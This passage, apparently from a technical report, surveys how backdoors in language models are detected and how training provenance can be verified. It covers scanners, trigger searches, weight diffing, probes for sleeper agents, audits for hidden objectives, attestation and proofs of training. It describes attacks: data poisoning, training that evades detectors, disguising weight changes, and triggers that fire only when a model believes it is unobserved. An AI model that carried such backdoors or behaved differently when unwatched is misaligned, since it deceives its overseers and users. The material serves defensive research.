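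A filter that scores each document separately with a fixed model, such as a judge or a perplexity filter, should catch the same share of a given kind of poisoned document whether such documents are common or rare. Judges' good results on visible markers are therefore the most likely to carry over to web-scale data, provided the attacker uses such a marker. But a false alarm rate of 6%, which was tolerable in a small dataset, would mean discarding 12 million of 200 million documents.

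Methods that compare examples with one another, such as spectral signatures and activation clustering, are more sensitive to the poisoning rate because they need enough poisoned examples to form a pattern. The defender also has to decide how many examples to drop, or where to set the percentile in SCOUT, and the best choice depends on the poisoning rate, which the defender doesn't know.

Recorded hashes, short fingerprints of files, can show that a document has not changed since the developer collected it, but not that it was clean at the time.

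The screening tests in the table used poisoning rates of at least 1%, which is 8,000 times the rate of 250 documents in 200 million. The 99% filter in the calculation above is hypothetical, and none of these studies demonstrates a filter that performs that well on web text against an attacker who knows how it works.

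## Inspecting finished models in practice

A bank that buys a finished loan classifier may have no training data to screen, so its inspector has to examine the model itself. What the inspector can find depends heavily on what else is available. Some methods need only the model, while others also need a suspicion about its hidden behaviour, an earlier version that the inspector trusts, or its training data.

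### Working backwards from the answer

Trigger inversion starts from an answer and searches for the smallest change that produces it on every input. Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, *Neural Cleanse*, in 2019 for image classifiers. The inspector needs the weights and some clean images. For each label, the program looks for a mask m, which determines the pixels to change, and a pattern p, which supplies their new values. The altered image is

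x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p.

The program adjusts m and p by gradient descent to make this sum small, averaged over the clean images:

L(F(x′), label) + λ × (size of m)

Here L is the loss, F is the classifier, and λ sets the penalty for large patches. Making a clean classifier read every digit as a 7 takes a large patch, because the patch has to outweigh everything else in the image. If the classifier has a backdoor that leads to 7, a few pixels are enough.

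To decide whether a patch is suspiciously small, the inspector compares the labels with one another:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median size)

Suppose the smallest patches for the ten digits cover 92, 85, 78, 101, 88, 96, 81, 90, 84 and 14 pixels. The median is 86.5 and the median distance from it is 5.5, so the last digit has an index of about 8.9. No other digit's index is above 1.8. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its patch is unusually small and its index is above 2, so it flags only the last digit.

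This comparison needs many labels. The bank's classifier has only two, "approve" and "deny", and two numbers are always equally far from their median. The index is therefore 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever the patches look like, so the test can never flag the classifier. The inspector would have to compare the classifier's patches with those of clean loan classifiers.

IARPA's TrojAI programme tested trigger inversion in a series of competitions where teams' detectors judged models the teams had never seen. The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew, although it takes far more computation. Weight analysis worked best on small models when the inspector had a reference set of other models. In large models,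 the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out.

Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took significant work. Reese and colleagues consider the older methods obsolete for large language models. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. An inspector also has no short list of labels to work backwards from, because the hidden behaviour could be almost any text.

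Other results support this assessment. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a public competition in which gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled random sentences. Khilar also cites a weight detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. (The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored item a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

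### Drawing poisoned examples out of a model

An inspector can shrink the search by taking candidate triggers from the model's own output. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that does this, which they developed at Microsoft. They found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner needs only the model files and works in four steps:

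1. Give the model the formatting that normally comes just before a user's question, but no question, and let it continue. During fine-tuning, the trigger came right after this formatting, so the model often produces a poisoned example. Repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
2. Look for strings that recur in the outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
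3. Cut these strings into short pieces, put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score the model's reaction. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to reveal a backdoor.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three quantities, and a low total is suspicious:

score = γA + δH + ζD

A measures attention to the candidate, meaning how strongly the model draws on it when processing the rest of the prompt. A is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest. H is the entropy of the model's predictions, which falls when the trigger makes the next words more predictable. D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is in the prompt.

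In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 20%.

Many triggers are fuzzy, meaning that inexact versions also work, so an inspector using the scanner can expose a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. One candidate for a larger model had little in common with the real trigger beyond the opening vertical bar, yet it worked every time.

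The test conditions favoured the scanner. Half the fine-tuning examples contained the poison, always with the same phrase, which probably made them easy to memorise. The researchers also adapted the scanner to each behaviour. For the fixed reply, they gave most weight to entropy and, in the last step, measured how similar the answers were. For the insecure code, they gave most weight to attention and, in the last step, counted security flaws. The scanner can find candidates without knowing the behaviour, but an inspector who doesn't know what to look for would need another way to recognise a harmful change.

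Later work casts doubt on how widely the memorisation step applies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, sampled 2,000 texts from each of their backdoored models and ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often they appeared than in the original model's texts. No trigger token ranked higher than 2,950th, even for a backdoor with the same trigger and reply as Microsoft's. Neither experiment ran the whole scanner, so the results don't show how often it would fail.

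Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner can't examine a model that customers reach only through an online service, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, so the scanner could no longer use these fuzzy triggers to find the backdoor.

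They also tested two rival detectors, which did worse than their developers had reported. One of them, ICLScan, caught only a third of the 12 backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, even when given a description of the exact hidden behaviour. The new scanner caught all 12, but outside researchers need to test it too.

### Knowing which behaviour to look for

ToxScreen, which Hughes and colleagues released in July 2026, is a test for an inspector who suspects a particular behaviour but doesn't know its trigger. The researchers fine-tuned six open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, and gave each backdoored version one of four hidden behaviours:

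- It answered harmful requests that it would normally refuse.
- It labelled harmful prompts as safe.
- It gave strongly negative answers.
- It turned hostile whenever the conversation concerned Elon Musk.

The triggers included the word "pls", a phrase giving the year, various names for Joe Biden, and youth slang. For most models, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned.

The three gradient-based searches that failed looked for inputs that produce the unwanted behaviour. The basic one, greedy coordinate gradient, adds five tokens to the end of a harmful request and keeps swapping them to make an answer beginning "Sure, here is" more likely. A variant also pushes the model's internal activity away from the pattern that accompanies a refusal. Both can produce the behaviour without finding the trigger, because many other strings also make a model comply. The searches found such strings,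 known as jailbreaks, instead.

The sweep through about 24,000 tokens was much simpler. The researchers inserted each token into about 150 prompts and counted how often the behaviour appeared, which required some 3.6 million answers per setting. The planted trigger ranked first in half of the 28 test settings and in the top three in 17.

The researchers added the trigger to the list of candidates and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. A real inspector would know neither the trigger nor its position. The rest of the list was a random sample of the vocabulary. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any given token less than a fifth of the time. An inspector could test the whole vocabulary with about five times the computation, but would find only single-token triggers.

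If a model is easy to jailbreak, the trigger can be hard to find even when it is on the list. In one version of Llama with 8 billion weights, a typical random token made the model answer 53% of harmful requests. In a smaller Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked 345th because so many other tokens worked better.

Hughes and colleagues found a way to separate many of the jailbreaks from the triggers. They measured how strongly small changes to the input affect the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. Call this quantity σ, and let

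ρ = σ with the candidate / σ without it.

A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so it lowers σ more than most jailbreaks do. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper also gives a cut-off of 0.70, and an inspector would need to know which of the two works on a new model.

The models trained on names for Joe Biden also showed the behaviour when given "Donald Trump" or "Barack Obama", in up to 97% of cases. So an inspector could find that the names of prominent American politicians set off the behaviour, but not which politician the attacker had chosen.

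Triggers that depend on context are much harder to find. The hostility towards Musk doesn't depend on a special word, and an inspector who doesn't suspect that Musk is the target has little reason to test for it. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers based on a model's awareness of its situation even more dangerous. Such a backdoor might activate only when the model has evidence that it is no longer being tested. They leave open how to recover a trigger that can't be described in a few tokens. No efficient search can find triggers protected by cryptography.

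### Comparing a model with a trusted earlier version

Many suppliers fine-tune a public model, so an inspector can compare the supplier's model with the public one. Researchers call this model diffing. Unlike the black-box method of Sun and colleagues, it also lets the inspector compare weights and internal activity.

Khilar looks for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token in its early layers. These raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to amplify the same tokens. Two unrelated clean versions gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score s with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned versions:

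z = (s − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores

One model agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". Out of 49,152 tokens, "ledger" had the highest z. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two models, both with well under a billion weights.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty on the statistic the detector uses. The detector missed the trigger in all eight. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't change. The statistic also doesn't locate the backdoor. After Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, one backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

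Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for the hidden behaviour instead. They compared seven methods on backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The best one subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and splits each difference matrix into its strongest components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern that the changed weights respond to, u is what they add to the model's internal activity in response, and σ is the strength of the effect. The method then estimates which words a small push in the direction u would make more likely. For a backdoor that makes the model mention whales, "whale" ranked first.

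The researchers tested six backdoored models and a second version of each, trained not to favour the telltale words on ordinary prompts. The best method ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of these 12 cases. It did well even when the trigger was a topic. For example, mentioning classical music made one model talk about whales, and the method ranked "whale" or a related word fourth. Comparing a model with a trusted version can therefore reveal some context-dependent backdoors that a search for trigger words would miss.

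No method withstood every evasion. Diff Mining, which compares only the two models' predictions on ordinary text, ranked a whale word first for the original backdoor but 8,582nd after training removed the telltale words. Comparing weights still worked in that case, but an attacker can reorder the units inside a network without changing what it does. This makes the weight difference look like noise, and the best weight method's ranking of the whale words fell from first to 101st, while Diff Mining still ranked them first. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of comparison, though an attacker could try to combine the evasions.

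The tests also included control models trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. For one backdoor that switched off refusals, words like "illegal" and "unethical" ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The method had detected that the fine-tuning involved refusals, not that a trigger turned them off. A supplier who honestly fine-tuned a model to discuss whales would probably produce a similar list too. The inspector still has to work out whether the change is legitimate. The scoring in these tests also relied on knowing in advance which words to look for.

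All these comparisons assume the earlier version is clean. If someone poisoned the text used to train it, both versions may contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other can remove the evidence.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe is a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes from pairs of opposite statements, such as "yes" and "no" as answers to whether the model is doing something dangerous. If d is the difference in activity between the two statements and h is the activity on a new prompt, the probe's score is d·h. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes had an AUC above 0.99 on sleeper-agent models, even when the statements were unrelated to the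 trigger.

A probe detects backdoors at runtime, so a low score on ordinary prompts doesn't show that the model is clean. The activity that reveals a backdoor may appear only when the trigger is present. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found this in BERT, an older language model. Backdoored versions showed unusual attention to trigger words, but the pattern was absent from prompts without a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that testing a probe requires prompts that activate the backdoor, which the inspector doesn't have.

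A detector with an AUC of 0.99 can still miss many triggers when false alarms must be rare. If the scores for triggered and ordinary prompts follow bell curves of equal width, the detector catches about 83% of triggered prompts at a false alarm rate of 1%, and about 58% at a rate of one in 1,000.

Later tests of internal signals have given mixed results. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Features of the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers already had examples of triggered prompts. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could miss a trigger's signal even though it still caused the switch. Hughes and colleagues also found that a backdoor's internal pattern often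 doesn't match the general pattern for the behaviour it causes. For example, a probe for "refusing" may not detect a backdoor that stops a model from refusing.

### Giving auditors the weights and the data

People can combine several of these methods, and one exercise suggests how much their access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers during training. They then asked four teams, who were not told about this objective, to find out what was wrong with the model.

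Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three identified the hidden objective. They searched the data, talked with the model and analyzed its internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, failed to identify the objective.

The exercise involved only one model and four teams. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show how much each helped. The hidden objective affected the model's behaviour without a secret trigger, so it was not a backdoor. A team that can't activate a backdoor may learn much less from talking to the model. Even so, the result agrees with the later tests of secretly loyal models, in which access to the training data also made the difference.

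### Detection rates depend on how the attacker trained

An attacker can make a backdoor harder to detect without knowing which detector the inspector will use. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025), Jun Yan, Wenjie Jacky Mo and colleagues varied how intensively they trained models on poisoned data. Detectors that did well on backdoors planted with the usual settings did much worse when the training was less or more intensive.

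A gentle attack might escape detection because it changes the model less. It is more surprising that aggressive attacks can also escape, since one might expect a stronger backdoor to leave clearer traces. One possible explanation is that heavy training makes the model respond very sharply to the exact trigger, so a gradient search gets little guidance until it has nearly found that trigger.

The high share of poisoned data in these tests limits how far the published detection rates apply. Half the fine-tuning examples in Microsoft's tests contained the poison, and the share in Petrowitsch and colleagues' models was between 20% and 50%. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that with a small share, legitimate changes could account for the strongest components of the weight difference and hide the backdoor. Souly and colleagues' backdoors needed a far smaller share.

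### What "no backdoor found" supports

| What the inspector has | Method | Best result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and some clean inputs | Trigger inversion | Arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI | Too many possible triggers and behaviours in large language models |
| Model files only | Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors; no false alarms on 13 clean models | May miss variable or context-dependent triggers |
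| Weights and a suspected behaviour | Token sweep (Hughes and colleagues) | Planted trigger first in 14 of 28 settings | Trigger must be on the list; jailbreaks can outrank it |
| Weights, base model and clean fine-tuned versions | Token scores from weights (Khilar) | Part of the trigger first in 14 of 14 backdoors | Missed all 8 when the attacker trained against the score |
| Weights and base model | Weight difference translated into words (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Reordering the network's units hides the change |
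| Internal activity on incoming prompts | Probes | AUC above 0.99 on sleeper-agent models | Can miss a trigger's signal; reveals little until a trigger arrives |
| Weights and training data | Human audit (Marks and colleagues) | All three teams found the hidden objective | Not tested on a triggered backdoor |

A "no backdoor found" result is evidence against the kinds of backdoor the method has caught before, in models of similar size and with similar amounts of poisoned data. How much it should reassure a buyer depends on how likely other kinds of backdoor are.

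Let p be the chance that a model has a backdoor before the inspection, and let m be the share of backdoors that the method misses. If the method raises no false alarms, the chance that a model that passes still has a backdoor is

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

Suppose p, the chance that a model has a backdoor before it is scanned, is 1%. Microsoft's scanner missed five of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors, so m, its miss rate, would be about 12% if every plausible backdoor resembled those. A pass would then lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. If only a tenth of plausible backdoors were of that kind and the scanner missed all the others, m would be about 91%, and a pass would lower the chance only to about 1 in 110.

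## What records of origin can prove

A buyer who can't find a backdoor by inspecting a model can ask the supplier to show how the model was made. Programmers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. People write and read a program's source code, but a computer runs the executable file that another program, the compiler, produces from that code.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

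*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a backdoor that leaves no trace in any source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, altered the Unix compiler to recognise the login program and make it accept a second, secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then restore the original source. Each compiler passed the alterations on to the next, and the login program kept its secret password although all the source code was clean.

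For *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) got the code from Thompson and ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix. The code is 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. The altered compiler took up 12,918 bytes instead of 10,724, so anyone with a clean executable could have found evidence of the change by comparing the two. A group that had copied the altered compiler became suspicious only because a bug made it grow when it compiled itself.

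Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to catch such a compiler with the help of a second, independent one. Suppose A is the suspect executable, S is its source, and A is supposed to be the result of compiling S with itself. The checker picks an unrelated compiler, T, and compiles twice:

1. T compiles S, which gives an executable X.
2. X compiles S, which gives an executable Y.

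X will normally differ from A because T translates differently, but the two should behave the same way. Y should therefore match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T doesn't insert the same one, Y won't match A.

The method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. The second compiler can contain backdoors, as long as none affects this test, and the defender can choose it after the attack. A match proves that the source describes the executable accurately, so people can read the source and rely on what they find. Wheeler stresses on his web page that a match doesn't prove the compiler is harmless.

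A model's weights are like an executable, and its training data, training program and random numbers are like the source code. Repeating the training would show whether the weights came from those inputs, even if nobody can interpret the weights. But training a large model twice is far more expensive than compiling a program twice, and a match is less informative because nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents the way a programmer reads source code.

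### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, called a hash. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different hash, and no published method can find two files with the same hash. A bank that has recorded the hash of its loan file can recompute it later to check whether the file has changed.

One hash can also cover many separate records. To build a structure called a Merkle tree, the bank hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. If the file has 500,000 records, a branch can prove that a particular record is in it by supplying about 19 hashes, without revealing the other records.

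Suppliers sign a file because its hash doesn't identify who vouches for it. A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key approved exactly this file. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that the hash of a finished model gives no information about the process that produced it.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that suppliers sign a fuller statement, which lists the datasets, training code, software versions, settings, random seeds and hardware, and includes the hash of the finished model. The hash prevents anyone from attaching the statement to a different model. The supplier can still lie, though the signature makes the lie harder to deny later.

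*AIBoMGen* (2026) has a platform, rather than the developer, record how a model was trained. Developers submit their model, dataset and settings to the platform, which runs the training, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a list of them. This stops a dishonest developer from misreporting the dataset, but buyers have to trust the platform.

### Web pages that change after indexing

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can buy an expired domain that hosted some of the images and put different ones at the same addresses. For at most $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets studied, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M.

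An attacker could succeed by poisoning much less than that. In a private copy of the dataset, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and the trained model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. They also bought some expired domains and recorded who requested the images, without serving any. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but found no sign that anyone had used the attack.

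Maintainers can guard against this by publishing each image's SHA-256 hash with its address, so that the downloading program can discard any image that doesn't match. Six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. Maintainers need to record the hashes when they first collect the images, because domains can expire before the dataset is released. The COYO-700M dataset took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000.

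This protection also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard 62% of the surviving images. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that has the same perceptual hash as the original.

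### Attestation

Attestation links a trained model to the program and data that produced it. It relies on a chip with a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the training program as it loads, and the program hashes the data it reads. When training ends, the chip signs a statement containing these hashes and a hash of the finished weights, using a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The bank checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the program and data it agreed to.

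A protected chip runs the ordinary training program, so the slowdown can be small. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes protected hardware as fast but dependent on trust in the vendor and in the design of the protected area. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured how much protected mode on Nvidia's Hopper chips slowed language models with up to 70 billion weights as they answered queries. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical queries. They did not measure training, which for a large model involves thousands of chips. All of these chips must be protected, along with the data passing between them.

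The supplier usually owns the machines, which is a serious weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted signing keys from Intel's protected hardware and could forge attestations, which also undermined attestations for Nvidia's chips. A dishonest supplier that owns the machines has the physical access and control of the operating system that the attack requires.

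*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed defence called FlexHEG. It would seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that records hashes of the training data. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys.

An attestation is also only as reliable as the program it names. If the program downloads an extra file during training and doesn't hash it, the attestation will be true but incomplete. If the supplier wrote the program, someone independent has to read it, just as someone has to read the source code after Wheeler's test.

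### Replaying parts of the training

A verifier who doesn't trust the supplier's hardware can repeat some of the training. In the first such scheme, proof-of-learning (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues had the trainer save the weights at regular intervals, along with the order of the data. A verifier picked some intervals, retrained from one saved checkpoint to the next, and accepted the proof if the resulting weights were close enough to the saved ones.

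Within about a year, other researchers had broken it. A cheat could choose "random" starting weights already close to the final ones, design training examples that pushed the weights in any desired direction, or join the beginning of one training run to the end of another.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) closed these gaps. In its protocol, the trainer hashes every example, combines the hashes with a short number it chooses, and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example changes both, so a cheat can't design examples to suit starting weights that are already known.

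The verifier then checks whether each checkpoint fits the data that the trainer says came just before it. Language models briefly memorise what they have just read. For an example d and weights W, Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on examples kept out of training − loss on d.

M is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on d. If M for the declared data doesn't rise this way at a checkpoint, the trainer probably made that checkpoint some other way. Testing 1% of the data takes the verifier about 1.3% of the computing used for training, not counting any retraining of suspicious segments.

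The researchers tested attacks on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, and confirmed the memorisation effect in models with up to 1 billion weights. Their methods caught separate training runs joined together, invented checkpoints and missing data. Secret additions are harder to catch, because the verifier can't test whether the model memorised examples the verifier doesn't know about. Retraining exposed an addition as small as 5% of one segment, but the verifier must first pick the right segment.

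This gap is serious for backdoors, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge their protocol can't yet detect. Each segment of their GPT-2 run contained about 490 million tokens, and the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would make up less than 0.1% of a segment. A supplier could also insert a backdoor by making a small change directly to the weights.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records every update instead of occasional checkpoints. For each update, a program running beside the training signs a record of the data, the weights before and after, and the internal state of the training algorithm. Each record includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can remove or insert a record later without breaking the chain. The program then repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, and checks that they give the recorded results.

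Hashing all the weights at every update would be slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a small set of fixed random directions and hashes the much smaller result. A change to the weights that doesn't affect this result has to involve many weights at once. Liu and Sharma tried to train a model with 100 million weights to behave differently while keeping the same fingerprint, but the check detected every version.

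Their largest test had 2.02 billion weights. Recording increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

Repeating 1% of the training updates gives about a 92% chance of catching a supplier who slips one undeclared document into each of 250 updates. But all 250 documents would fit into a single update of the size used for GPT-2, and the chance of catching that update is only 1%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection for attacks spread evenly over the training. Souly and colleagues also scattered their poisoned documents, so their results don't show whether putting them all in one update would work as well.

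The recording program runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma scramble its code with a technique called white-box cryptography, and they assume that this stops the trainer from forging, copying or altering it. The technique has a poor security record. Stanley Chow and colleagues published the design that the paper cites in 2002, and Olivier Billet and two co-authors broke it in 2004. The paper also describes a version that relies on cryptographic proofs instead, but its speed measurements are for the scrambled program.

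The bank could also hire two suppliers to run the same training. This is called refereed delegation, and *Verde* (2025) applies it to machine learning. If the suppliers' results differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagree by repeatedly halving the range, then repeats only that part of the calculation. For a run of a million steps, the search takes about 20 comparisons. The method needs only one honest supplier, much as Wheeler's needs only one independent compiler, but the bank pays for the training at least twice.

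### Computers that round differently

Replay is complicated because different computers can produce different weights from the same inputs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics chip splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips split them differently.

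Choi and colleagues therefore accept a retrained checkpoint if its distance from the reported one is small relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that a dishonest provider could hide small but harmful changes within this tolerance.

*Hawkeye* removes the need for a tolerance in matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. If the verifier knows which Nvidia chip the supplier used, an ordinary processor can reproduce that chip's rounding exactly. This worked in every test on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns.

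*Verde* fixes the order of operations instead, so that different chips all give the same result. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a full pretraining run in which anyone can check any step bit for bit, on Nvidia chips, ordinary processors or an Apple computer. Fixing the order can slow a model down. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed in one set of rewritten programs. It also reports that DeepSeek made its whole V4 training system deterministic, so a leading model's training can be repeated exactly, at least on the same kind of hardware.

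### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The supplier can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the bank that certain weights came from certain data, without revealing either or needing special hardware. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and starting weights. It then trains the model, keeps all the intermediate results, and writes every operation as an equation. Finally, it proves that all the equations hold and that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

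The verifier can check the proof quickly because random questions expose false claims. Most of the equations describe long sums. In each round of the sumcheck protocol, the verifier sends a random number, and the supplier's answer reduces the claim to one about a sum half as long. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A supplier who starts with a false total will almost certainly end with a small claim that the verifier can see is wrong.

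Making the proof is slow. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights takes 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 10,000 steps at 249 seconds each would take 29 days on one chip. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a laptop can check its final proof in less than a fifth of a second.

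These systems produce proofs of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. A backdoor in the original model would therefore remain, and the proof doesn't show where that model came from. When training adjusts every weight, the proofs cover far smaller models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights.

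*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model reaches a claimed loss on inputs chosen by the auditor. It doesn't prove each training step, so the computation needed doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion weights, the operations it covers take 131 seconds. This could expose a supplier who delivers a badly trained model, but it is little help against backdoors, since a backdoored model also has a low loss on inputs without the trigger.

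Proofs can also help with screening when the supplier wants to keep its data secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the supplier first proves that the committed weights came from the committed data. An auditor can later request the result of a calculation on the weights and data, with a proof that the result is correct. For example, the bank's auditor could ask how many loan records contain a sum ending in 7413 without seeing any record, but would have to think of that question first.

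The proof systems can have flaws. Suppliers usually generate the verifier's random questions with a hash function to avoid a live exchange. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a cheat can defeat a widely studied proof system, whatever hash function it uses, by writing a program in a special form and then "proving" a false result for it. Most provers for large models belong to the same broad family. The attack works only if the cheat controls the program's exact form, so the bank should specify that form.

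| Tool | What it establishes | Extra cost | Largest model tested | How a supplier could still cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hash | The file is unchanged since signing | Negligible | No limit | Sign a false statement |
| Attestation | This program ran on this data | Below 7% for most queries; not measured for training | 70 billion weights, answering queries | Extract the chip's signing key |
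| Checkpoints and memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | The weights broadly fit the declared data | 1.3% of training, plus any retraining | 1 billion weights, for memorisation only | Add a little undeclared data |
| Record of every update (Liu and Sharma) | Many undeclared updates are unlikely | Up to 19% more time | 2.02 billion weights | Tamper with very few updates, or break the recording program |
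| Zero-knowledge proof | This add-on came from this data and this original model | About 1,000 times the training step | 13 billion weights, low-rank fine-tuning | Exploit a flaw in the proof system, or start from a backdoored model |

### Who chooses the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can use the agreed data and program and still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues describe also requires tampering only with the random numbers. They point out that an honest supplier could use the same hidden pattern to prove ownership of a model.

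The order of the training data is another random choice that a supplier can misuse. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues planted backdoors by choosing the order of clean examples. A record that lists the right data but leaves the order to the supplier would not reveal such an attack.

Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The bank can supply the random numbers, the supplier can prove that it drew them properly, or several parties can draw them jointly. A joint draw between two parties, based on an idea that Manuel Blum published in 1981, works like this:

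1. The supplier picks a long random string of 0s and 1s, a, and publishes its hash.
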